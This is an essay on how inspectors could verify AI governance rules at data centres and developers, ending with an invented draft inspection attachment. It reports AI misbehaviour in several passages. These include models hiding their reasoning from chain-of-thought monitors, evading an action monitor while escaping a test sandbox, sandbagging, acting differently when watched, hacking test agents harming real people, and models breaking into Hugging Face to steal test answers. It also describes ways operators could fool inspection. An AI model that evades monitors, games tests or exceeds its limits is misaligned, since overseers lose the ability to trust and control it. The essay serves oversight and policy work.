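Inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre and confirm that the weights they tested are the ones the developer declared. They cannot yet reliably tell what a large cluster has been computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

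In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims, that those models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin with relatively little preparation, but they expect people to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

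### Counting the chips

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. The counterpart to a nuclear plant's stock list is a confidential hardware inventory report, in which a developer or data-centre operator would list its chips, servers, memory, storage, and networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rated its feasibility as low, mainly because no central body has the power to demand such reports. A national regulator would face less difficulty, since it would need only a domestic law.

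Inspectors do not have to check every chip on the list. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips, and inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If they check n chips out of N, the chance that a particular missing chip is not in their sample is 1 − n/N. If d chips are missing, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing the discrepancy that the inspectors are willing to accept, gives:

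n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

With β at 5 percent, the numbers are:

| Missing chips | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 10 | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The right sample size depends on what someone could do with the missing chips. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would then take about 290 days on 1,000 chips and nearly eight years on 100. Inspectors worried about runs of that size could reasonably settle for about 300 checks.

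Those checks may still be disruptive. The 300 chips could be in almost as many servers, and reading a serial number may require switching a server off and opening it.

The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample, borrow chips from another site or forge serial numbers. Reading the serial numbers through software is quicker, but the operator controls that software. Inspectors who sample only from the list cannot find chips that the operator left off it, so they also have to walk through the halls, pick servers themselves and check that each one is listed.

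Inspectors could count the chips in a rack, seal it, and later check only the seal. Sealing works less well for racks than for stored fuel assemblies, because technicians regularly open racks to replace faulty parts. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks that could take place between visits. One is a short-notice request to return randomly chosen chips. Another measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within a millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. The paper rates this method as not invasive. It would fail if someone copied the chip's secret key to another device, which could then answer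 in the chip's place.

Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The findings would be moderately commercially sensitive, because an inventory would reveal how much computing power a company has and which suppliers it uses, but very little about how it trains its models.

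### Power and network readings

A complete inventory shows that the chips are present but not what they are doing. The electric current they draw provides some evidence of this, because its pattern is different when chips train a model than when they answer users' prompts.

For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the declared work, answering prompts and idling, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, the detector flagged all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

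Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that two of them reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but one of these detected only 43 percent of training that was disguised in a way it had not been fitted to.

Kimpson's method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. Inspectors will notice if they forgot to record the chip idling, because the alarm will go off almost constantly whenever the chip idles, but they may not notice if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed training that ran alongside the declared work. It still flagged ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it with a known training run would have thought it was working.

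These results come from a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. At the same error rate, inspectors with a probe on each of 100,000 chips would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who studies it and adapts.

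Network traffic is another source of evidence. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device would compute a *hash* of the traffic, a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. Inspectors would keep only the hashes, leaving the data with the operator.

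Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secured facility. Computers there would check that the data came from the declared work, without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 checks would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. As with the chips, the number of checks needed depends on the share of false records and hardly on the total number of records.

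The hashes disclose almost nothing. The operator receives part of the light from the cable that carries them to the inspectors, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The device would also rewrite the parts of each data packet in which an operator could hide a message, and change the packets' timing. Storage is a larger burden, because the operator has to keep everything it might have to produce. A link running constantly at 100 gigabits a second, a typical speed at the edge of a data centre, would fill about a petabyte a day.

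Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of undeclared work out through the cables, but it would not directly prevent the work. Someone could still carry the results out on a drive, so the design relies on guards or cameras at the site.

### Balancing the log against the chips

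The software that assigns jobs to chips keeps a record of what ran, when and on how many chips. Inspectors could use this record to draw up something like a material balance. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the log accounts for 70 million, including idle time and repairs:

72 million available − 70 million logged = 2 million chip-hours unaccounted for

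That is as much as about 2,800 chips could do in the whole month.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar system for whole companies. Each company would keep a database of its workloads, recording the chip-hours each one used and details such as the type of work, user and model. It would then publish the share of its computing power spent on making models more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power, and Anthropic says it wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

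A log of chip-hours can add up correctly and still be false, because an operator could label a secret training run as customer service without changing the total. Inspectors at the fuel factory could check a record by weighing a drum again, but nobody can remeasure last month's chip-hours. Power readings made at the time could expose the false label, so logs and power readings work best together.

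Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. In the example above, 6 percent would be 4.3 million chip-hours a month, enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An operator could hide a training run of 10²⁵ operations within that margin in two months.

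Logs also disclose more than chip counts. A job schedule shows how much effort a company puts into each line of research, and a training log contains the settings and data mixture that competitors would most like to copy. Anthropic redacted METR's report on its research to protect information of this kind. Even full access does not guarantee a clear answer. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

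### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors can test a log by repeating some of the work it describes. During training, the developer gives the inspectors the hash of each checkpoint, so the developer cannot replace the checkpoint later. The inspectors then choose a stretch of the run at random. A trusted computer loads the checkpoint from the start of that stretch, trains it on the logged data with the logged settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If they match, the log is probably accurate for that stretch.

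The sampling formula applies here too. Suppose the developer has falsified 5 percent of the stretches. Checking about 60 of them gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, whether the run has 1,000 stretches or 100,000. Shorter stretches are therefore much cheaper to check but require more storage:

| Stretches in the run | Share of the training to repeat | Storage, at 10 terabytes per checkpoint |
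|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 6 percent | 10 petabytes |
| 100,000 | About 0.06 percent | 1,000 petabytes |

For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost six months for the first option and less than two days for the second.

Repeating the work rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Chips may add long lists of figures in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so inspectors have to accept small differences. A developer might be able to hide something within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, which is how to detect code or data designed to pass a partial re-run while doing something else. Reinforcement learning is even harder to repeat, because the model produces much of its own training material and may have used websites or tools that have since changed.

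Inspectors could also examine the training data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that if an agreement limited the use of AI-written text, for example, inspectors could scan the logged data with software that detects such text. The paper also warns that these checks cover only monitored chips. A successful re-run confirms the training that the developer declared, but doesn't show that the developer declared all its training.

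Re-running requires the most sensitive material, since the trusted computer has to hold the weights, data and code. Harack and colleagues suggest building a jointly verified data centre that can run private computations. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure. These are still proposals, so for now a developer would have to either let inspectors work on its own machines or hand over its secrets.

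### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker record

Several evaluators can already read models' raw chains of thought. These are some of the most useful records an inspector could ask for, because a model planning to deceive someone may write down the plan. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that report, says some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

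The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this much work without writing it down can also make a fairly complicated decision without leaving a trace in the transcript.

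Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Records of a model's actions do not fully make up for the loss. In another test, the institute told models to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor watched only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

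The model tested lacked its usual safeguards, and it refused to attempt an escape in 64 percent of the runs. Undetected escapes therefore occurred in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

Transcripts are still worth reading because a written plan to deceive is strong evidence, but the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for earlier models.

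### Identifying and testing the weights

Inspectors can use a hash to confirm that evaluators tested the same model the developer declared. A model with a trillion parameters might take up 2 terabytes, while its hash, computed with a common method, takes up 32 bytes. If the developer registers the hash before the tests, inspectors can recompute it from the file on the test machine and compare the two. This check works today, costs little and reveals nothing useful about the weights.

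The hash identifies one exact file. It changes completely if the developer compresses the weights to make the model cheaper to run, even though the model may behave almost identically. It also changes completely if the developer trains the model further to make it more dangerous. Inspectors cannot tell from the hashes alone which has happened, so the developer has to register each version and explain how it was made. Inspectors may have to repeat some of the tests.

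Customers could also be using a different model from the one in the file. To check this, inspectors could send prompts through the public service and compare the answers with those from the declared weights. The answers may differ even if the weights are the same, either for the same reason that training varies or because the developer has added hidden instructions or filters.

Security features built into the chips could eventually record which weights were loaded. Baker and colleagues think such features could offer the most transparency, but they also see serious security problems, including the risk that one side cannot trust the chips' maker.

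A matching hash does not show whether the model is safe. To assess that, evaluators have to run the model, either on the developer's machines or on their own. Using the developer's machines keeps the weights in place, but the developer may see the tests and could train its next model to pass them. If the developer sends the weights to the evaluators instead, the tests stay secret, but the evaluators' computers become a target for thieves.

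The evaluators' own setup can also fail. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents it was testing for hacking skills had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It had resumed most of its testing by October. Evaluators who want developers to trust them with weights would need at least this level of security.

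The model's behaviour may also make the results misleading. Harack and colleagues list *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, as an open-ended problem for evaluations. The British institute found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. Evaluators can therefore underestimate what a model can do even when a hash proves that they tested the right file.

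### Uranium is conserved, and weights are not

A more basic objection is that nuclear accounting depends on a physical fact, which is that uranium cannot be copied. If a kilogram leaves the store, an inspector can weigh what remains and find the shortfall. Model weights are information, so someone can copy them and leave the original untouched. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a link of 100 gigabits a second would take less than three minutes. Cankaya and colleagues add that computing power has many more civilian and military uses than the material for a nuclear bomb does. An operator may use the same chip to train a dangerous model one night and to process customers' questions the next morning.

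The objection is weakest for chips. An operator cannot copy a chip, and inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel assemblies. AI chips are also very hard to make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The parties to an agreement could therefore track new chips from the factory onwards. Harack and colleagues think computing hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset.

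Chip-hours are also conserved in a limited sense. A chip that spends an hour on training cannot spend the same hour on something else at full speed, so the hours in a log should add up. But the total does not show what the hours were used for, whereas a laboratory can determine a sample's enrichment without asking the operator. Kimpson's readings of a chip's electrical current come closest to such a measurement. They are evidence of what software the chip is running, but the pattern of current is not a fixed property of the chip, because the operator can change the software.

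Inspectors can best deal with the problem of copied weights by checking only whether the model they tested is the one in use. For this, they need to identify the model on the machines that serve customers, but they do not need to find every copy. This check does not help if the rule is meant to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, because every hash at the developer's data centre would still match after someone stole a copy.

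Limiting how fast data can leave the building would slow future thefts. At 10 megabits a second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take more than 18 days instead of three minutes, giving someone time to notice. A data centre that serves millions of customers could not work at that speed, so the limit would suit only clusters used for research and training.

Nuclear inspectors have faced some of these difficulties too. They cannot determine a centrifuge's full capacity by looking at it, and knowledge of how to build one can spread as easily as weights. Nuclear safeguards have still been useful, because a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium. An AI model likewise requires chips, but the number needed can fall quickly.

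### Capable models need fewer operations

A bomb needs roughly the same amount of uranium as it did decades ago, but AI developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art.

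Regulators have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for deciding which models to cover. Anthropic called the figure a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold could miss some capable models, and that since June the company had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He also wanted rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

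A lower threshold mainly means more work for inspectors at declared data centres. They can count the same chips and read the same logs, but they need larger samples and smaller margins of error. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate already accounts for part of this problem, because it assumes that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers can split training across many small sites.

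Hidden data centres are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, so a cluster large enough to do this within a year would be near the limit of reliable detection. In the same time, 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, using about a megawatt in an ordinary-looking building.

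Outsiders also know the location of only a minority of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which identified facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but some of the remaining 4.5 million have no known owner. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the number of untraced chips from growing, but inspectors would still have to find those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding them to be the first part of verification to become impractical as the threshold falls.

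In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is true, and thresholds may still catch the strongest models when they first appear. Thresholds are less likely to catch equally capable models built by others a year or two later, which will probably need much less computation.

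Developers could agree to limit a measure closer to a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Inspectors could read the loss in the training log and check it by running the saved weights on an agreed set of texts, which would take far less computation than repeating the training. But Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable.

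## What would an attachment for an AI developer or data centre say?

An AI attachment would specify which machines, records and models inspectors may check, when they may check them and what they must leave alone. Much of a nuclear attachment could serve as a template. The main complication is that AI developers often train their models in another company's data centre. The developer then holds the logs and weights, while the data centre's owner controls the chips, the power supply and access to the building.

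### An illustrative attachment

The draft below is an invented example involving two fictional companies. Larkfield, a developer, trains its models on 100,000 chips in a data centre owned by Tern, a hosting company. The chips fill three halls, and a fourth holds ordinary web servers for Tern's other customers. The draft assumes that a national law already requires large developers and data centres to admit a public inspectorate, and leaves the details to an attachment. The inspectorate employs inspectors, who check chips and records, and appoints evaluators, who test models.

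> *1. Parties.* The inspectorate, Larkfield and Tern are the parties. None of them alone may suspend any part of this attachment. Until all three have signed, inspectors may enter any room that contains chips Larkfield uses, and may read any record about those chips.

A nuclear operator does not sign its facility attachment, so American regulators have to write the terms into the plant's licence. That step is unnecessary if both companies sign, but either could then delay. The last sentence discourages delay in the same way as the wider access that nuclear inspectors have before an attachment exists. The ban on suspension is a response to Iran's dispute with the IAEA over Code 3.1.

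> *2. Covered systems.* This attachment covers the 100,000 chips listed in Annex A, the software that assigns jobs to them, and any model that Larkfield trains with more than 10²⁵ operations at any site. It also covers any other model that Larkfield uses to carry out AI research with little human direction.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster needs about three days to complete 10²⁵ operations. A covered training run could therefore begin and end between two monthly visits, so Larkfield has to register it beforehand. The last sentence is there because developers can now train some very capable models with relatively little computation.

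A stricter law would need a different attachment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring above 10²². Larkfield's cluster would pass the approval threshold in about four minutes and the ban threshold in seven hours. Inspectors would have to approve almost every substantial job, and they would probably need a permanent office in the building.

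> *3. Measurement points.* Inspectors may measure, observe or apply seals at the points in this table.

| Point | What inspectors check | Who gives access |
|---|---|---|
| Loading dock | Chips that arrive or leave | Tern |
| Halls 1 to 3 | Chips in stock, by serial number | Tern |
| Repair room | Faulty and spare chips | Tern |
| Power supply to each hall | Whether the current fits the declared work | Tern |
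| Outside network link | Hashes of the data entering and leaving | Tern and Larkfield |
| Job scheduler | Chip-hours used by each job | Larkfield |
| Checkpoint store | Hashes of saved weights | Larkfield |
| Machines that serve customers | Whether the model in use is the one evaluators tested | Larkfield |

Monitoring the loading dock has a precedent in arms control. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* The repair room is on the list because technicians often replace chips, and someone could take a working chip out of the building by recording it as faulty. The row for the network link would take effect only once someone builds the device that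 Cankaya and colleagues designed.

> *4. Records.* Tern keeps the chip inventory, repair records, entry log and power readings for five years. Larkfield keeps job logs, training settings and the hash of every checkpoint for five years. It keeps the code, data and full checkpoints of a covered run for one year after the run ends. The companies keep the network data behind the hashes for 60 days.

INFCIRC/153 requires nuclear records to be kept for at least five years. Logs and hashes take up little space, but the checkpoints from one run could fill 10 petabytes, and 60 days of network data could fill another 60 petabytes. Keeping the checkpoints and network data for less time saves money but limits what inspectors can investigate. An inspector who becomes suspicious in June about data that left the building in February would have only the hashes.

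*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests going further by having developers submit the code for a training run to inspectors, who would check it for prohibited new methods. In this draft, Larkfield does not submit its code, because the assumed law does not restrict methods.

> *5. Visits.* Inspectors may make one routine visit a month with 24 hours' notice and up to six visits a year without notice. They choose the chips to examine after they arrive. Staff may answer questions about covered systems, and neither company may penalise them for doing so. Visits to the data centre may not exceed 300 inspector-days a year.

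Before a visit, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would have the company send a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping records and the names of the people who will accompany the inspectors. A 2026 indictment illustrates why the names matter. US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check people's credentials and test whether the machines work, as well as read the labels. Inspecting by video would be cheaper, but the same paper warns that a company could use AI to fake the footage.

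Inspectors have little time even without fraud. Checking 300 chips is enough to notice a shortage of 1,000, and two inspectors working three eight-hour days have just under ten minutes for each chip.

The draft leaves out the most demanding kind of audit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale whose top level adds destructive tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. The scale's creators consider this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

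> *6. Access to weights.* Inspectors may recompute the hash of any covered model. Evaluators may run the model, with and without its safeguards, on machines at Larkfield's premises that Larkfield cannot monitor during the test. They may examine or alter the weights only to answer a written question that these tests cannot answer. Nobody may take the weights away.

The clause follows the order that worked for centrifuge halls, where inspectors state a question and then get the smallest disclosure that answers it. Here, they get a hash first and then a test run. If evaluators suspect that a model is performing badly on purpose, they may need to train it further or look at its internal workings, which would require Larkfield to reveal more.

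> *7. Protected areas.* In Hall 4, inspectors may look for AI chips but may not read data or connect equipment. Larkfield may conceal research unconnected to a covered system. A company that conceals something must offer inspectors another way to answer their question.

Tern's other customers have not agreed to any inspection, but if Hall 4 were completely closed, someone could hide chips there. Larkfield's exemption is riskier, because the company initially decides which projects count as unrelated. Inspectors can check its claims against the job log, and Larkfield would need a good explanation for exempting a project that has used 5 million chip-hours.

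> *8. Reports.* Larkfield registers each covered run before it starts, listing its purpose, planned operations and sites. Each run receives an identifier. Every month, Tern reports changes in the chip inventory, and both companies report the chip-hours for each identifier. The inspectorate sends both companies its findings within 60 days of a visit. Once a year it publishes its conclusions and lists the subjects it had to leave out.

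> *9. Incidents.* A company informs the inspectorate within 24 hours if it has reason to believe that weights have left an approved machine, that a model has acted outside the limits of a test, or that more than 50 chips are missing. This includes cases where someone outside the company noticed first.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why the last sentence is useful. AI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own internal testing. If the deadline had been counted from OpenAI's discovery, the count would have started days late.

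> *10. Changes.* The companies notify the inspectorate as soon as they decide to add more than 1,000 chips, move a covered run, send weights to another site or company, or replace the job scheduler. The parties review every annex twice a year.

> *11. Disputes.* A joint commission of the three parties meets within seven days of a complaint. If it has not agreed after 14 days, an arbitrator the parties chose in advance decides within 30 days. Access continues in the meantime, except to the disputed item, which stays under seal.

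The draft models its commission on the one that the United States and the Soviet Union created for START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the START I commission met several times a year, could hold a special session if either side asked, and decided by consensus. It resolved the disputes that arose under the treaty. Its successor under New START stopped meeting after October 2021, and Russia later suspended its participation in that treaty. Because a body that needs everyone's consent cannot decide anything when one side stays away, the draft adds an arbitrator. For a log or a set of weights, the seal would be a registered hash and a copy that neither side can delete.

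### One attachment per developer or per data centre?

The draft combines two attachments that could be separate. One for Larkfield would cover its models, staff and logs at every site, and one for Tern would cover the chips, power supply and doors of one building, whoever the customer was.

Some proposals focus on the developer and others on the chips. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", which would give American and Chinese inspectors physical access to the leading developers in both countries. The inspectors could also read internal messages, work logs, code and data on the use of computing power, but could not change anything. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility, and inspectors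 would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

Suppose Larkfield ends its lease and rents chips from another company. Its attachment still covers the new logs and models, but gives inspectors no right to enter the new building. Tern's attachment still covers the 100,000 chips, which a different customer now uses, perhaps through an intermediary. Inspectors can count those chips and measure their power, but Tern may know nothing about its customer beyond the name on the contract. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes audits of how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. It rates their effectiveness as medium and notes that nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

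Reports from individual data centres could also miss a training run that was split among them. If a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations were divided equally among four data centres, each would perform 5 × 10²⁴, and all four owners could truthfully report that nobody had passed the threshold of 10²⁵ in their building. Larkfield's logs would show the total, provided nobody had falsified them.

Neither document works well if Larkfield sends its weights abroad. A 2-terabyte model is about 0.2 percent of what a link of 100 gigabits a second can carry in a day, so inspectors at Tern would probably not notice the transfer. Larkfield's attachment requires it to report the transfer, but an inspectorate created by national law cannot enter a foreign data centre. Two countries with similar AI attachments could match their reports of transferred weights, as the IAEA does with uranium shipments, but only for transfers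 that the companies declare. Checking Larkfield's stock would not reveal an undeclared copy, because copying the weights removes nothing from the stock.

A linked pair of attachments would solve the problem of divided training by using the identifier in clause 8. Larkfield attaches the identifier to every job in the run, each data centre reports the chip-hours it supplied under that identifier, and the inspectorate adds up the reports. Suppose Larkfield registers a run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 69.4 million chip-hours, and divides it equally among four data centres. Each should report about 17.4 million chip-hours. If three do so and the fourth reports 21.4 million, inspectors can ask about the extra 4 million, which is enough for nearly 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

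Larkfield could also leave the identifier off some jobs. The owner would then report a large amount of computing for Larkfield that belongs to no registered run, and inspectors could ask what it was. Larkfield would need the owner's help to hide it, and an owner that charges by the chip-hour has a commercial reason to record the hours accurately.

This second record is much weaker if the developer owns the data centre, because one company then writes both reports. Inspectors would then have to rely more on their own power-supply readings. The pair also works across a border only if both countries take part and accept the same identifiers. When the chips are rented, the pair is clearly better than either document alone, because it connects a customer's declared work to a particular set of machines.

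### An effort ceiling for data centres

The limit of 300 inspector-days in clause 5 comes from a rule similar to the nuclear formula for plants with plutonium:

Ceiling = 30 × √(thousands of chips)

| Chips at the site | Inspector-days per year | Inspector-days per 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 25,000 | 150 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | About 949 | About 0.9 |

At Tern, twelve monthly three-day visits by two inspectors would take 72 inspector-days. Six unannounced two-day visits by two inspectors would take 24, and a yearly five-day stocktaking by ten inspectors would take 50. The total of 146 leaves a reserve of 154 for following up problems.

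The rule gives owners an incentive to put their chips in one place. A single site with 100,000 chips has a ceiling of 300 inspector-days, while four sites with 25,000 each have a combined ceiling of 600. This is partly desirable, since inspectors would rather visit one large building than four smaller ones. But the largest clusters, which can train the most powerful models, get the least inspection per chip.

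It also counts an old chip and a new one equally. If Tern replaced its 100,000 chips with 50,000 that were twice as fast, the ceiling would fall from 300 to about 212, although the site could do as much work as before. Regulators could fix this by weighting chips by their speed, much as effective kilograms weight uranium by its enrichment.

Weighting would not account for better training methods. The ceiling would stay the same even if a new method halved the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model. PRCP (2024) points out that the IAEA can plan its work around fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, while a significant quantity of computing power "will always be a moving target".

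A count of chips also does not reflect how they are used, so a site that only answers customers' questions gets the same ceiling as one that trains new models with the same number of chips. The rule leaves out evaluators' work at the developer too, although reading logs and testing models may take more skilled time than checking serial numbers. An attachment for a developer would need a separate allowance, perhaps based on the number of covered models.

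The total inspection effort depends heavily on how many sites the law covers. If all of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips were in sites of 100,000 chips each, the sites' ceilings would add up to about 60,600 inspector-days a year. At the level of effort planned for Tern, the total would be about 29,500, roughly twice the number of calendar days IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimated that inspections limited to large-scale AI development would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. That now looks somewhat optimistic if inspectors visit every site monthly, but fewer visits could be enough for many sites.

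### Pay, pace and the nuclear comparison

Hiring inspectors may be harder than paying for their travel. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University, inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years' service.

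Specialist inspectors would cost little compared with the equipment they inspect. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion. Ten specialists at $3 million a year each would cost $30 million a year, about 1 percent of the price of the chips, and a fee on data centres could cover this. Technicians on ordinary salaries could do most of the chip counting. Whether a public body may pay far above its normal scale is a harder question. It would also have to prevent its inspectors from going easy on companies that might hire them next.

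The second objection from Uppsala is about speed. The inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and still largely work, because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. This favours putting the details in an attachment, which the parties can revise without reopening the law. But even an attachment can be slow to agree. Britain's nuclear arrangements took 443 days just to reach the Council for approval, and an AI attachment that took as long might describe a cluster and a training method that the developer no longer used. The draft's wide access before signature and its twice-yearly reviews would reduce this problem, but only if the inspectorate has enough staff to carry out the reviews.

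Some changes happen too fast for scheduled visits to catch. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, notes that a developer might switch off an important safety feature in minutes, and suggests that trustworthy AI auditors could help to monitor such changes. The Uppsala analysis proposes continuous monitoring as the main check, with inspections to investigate anomalies. An attachment could specify which automatic records go to the inspectorate, although someone would still have to verify them.

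Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the nuclear model as a whole in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons, and that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. They also argue that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They would rather build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

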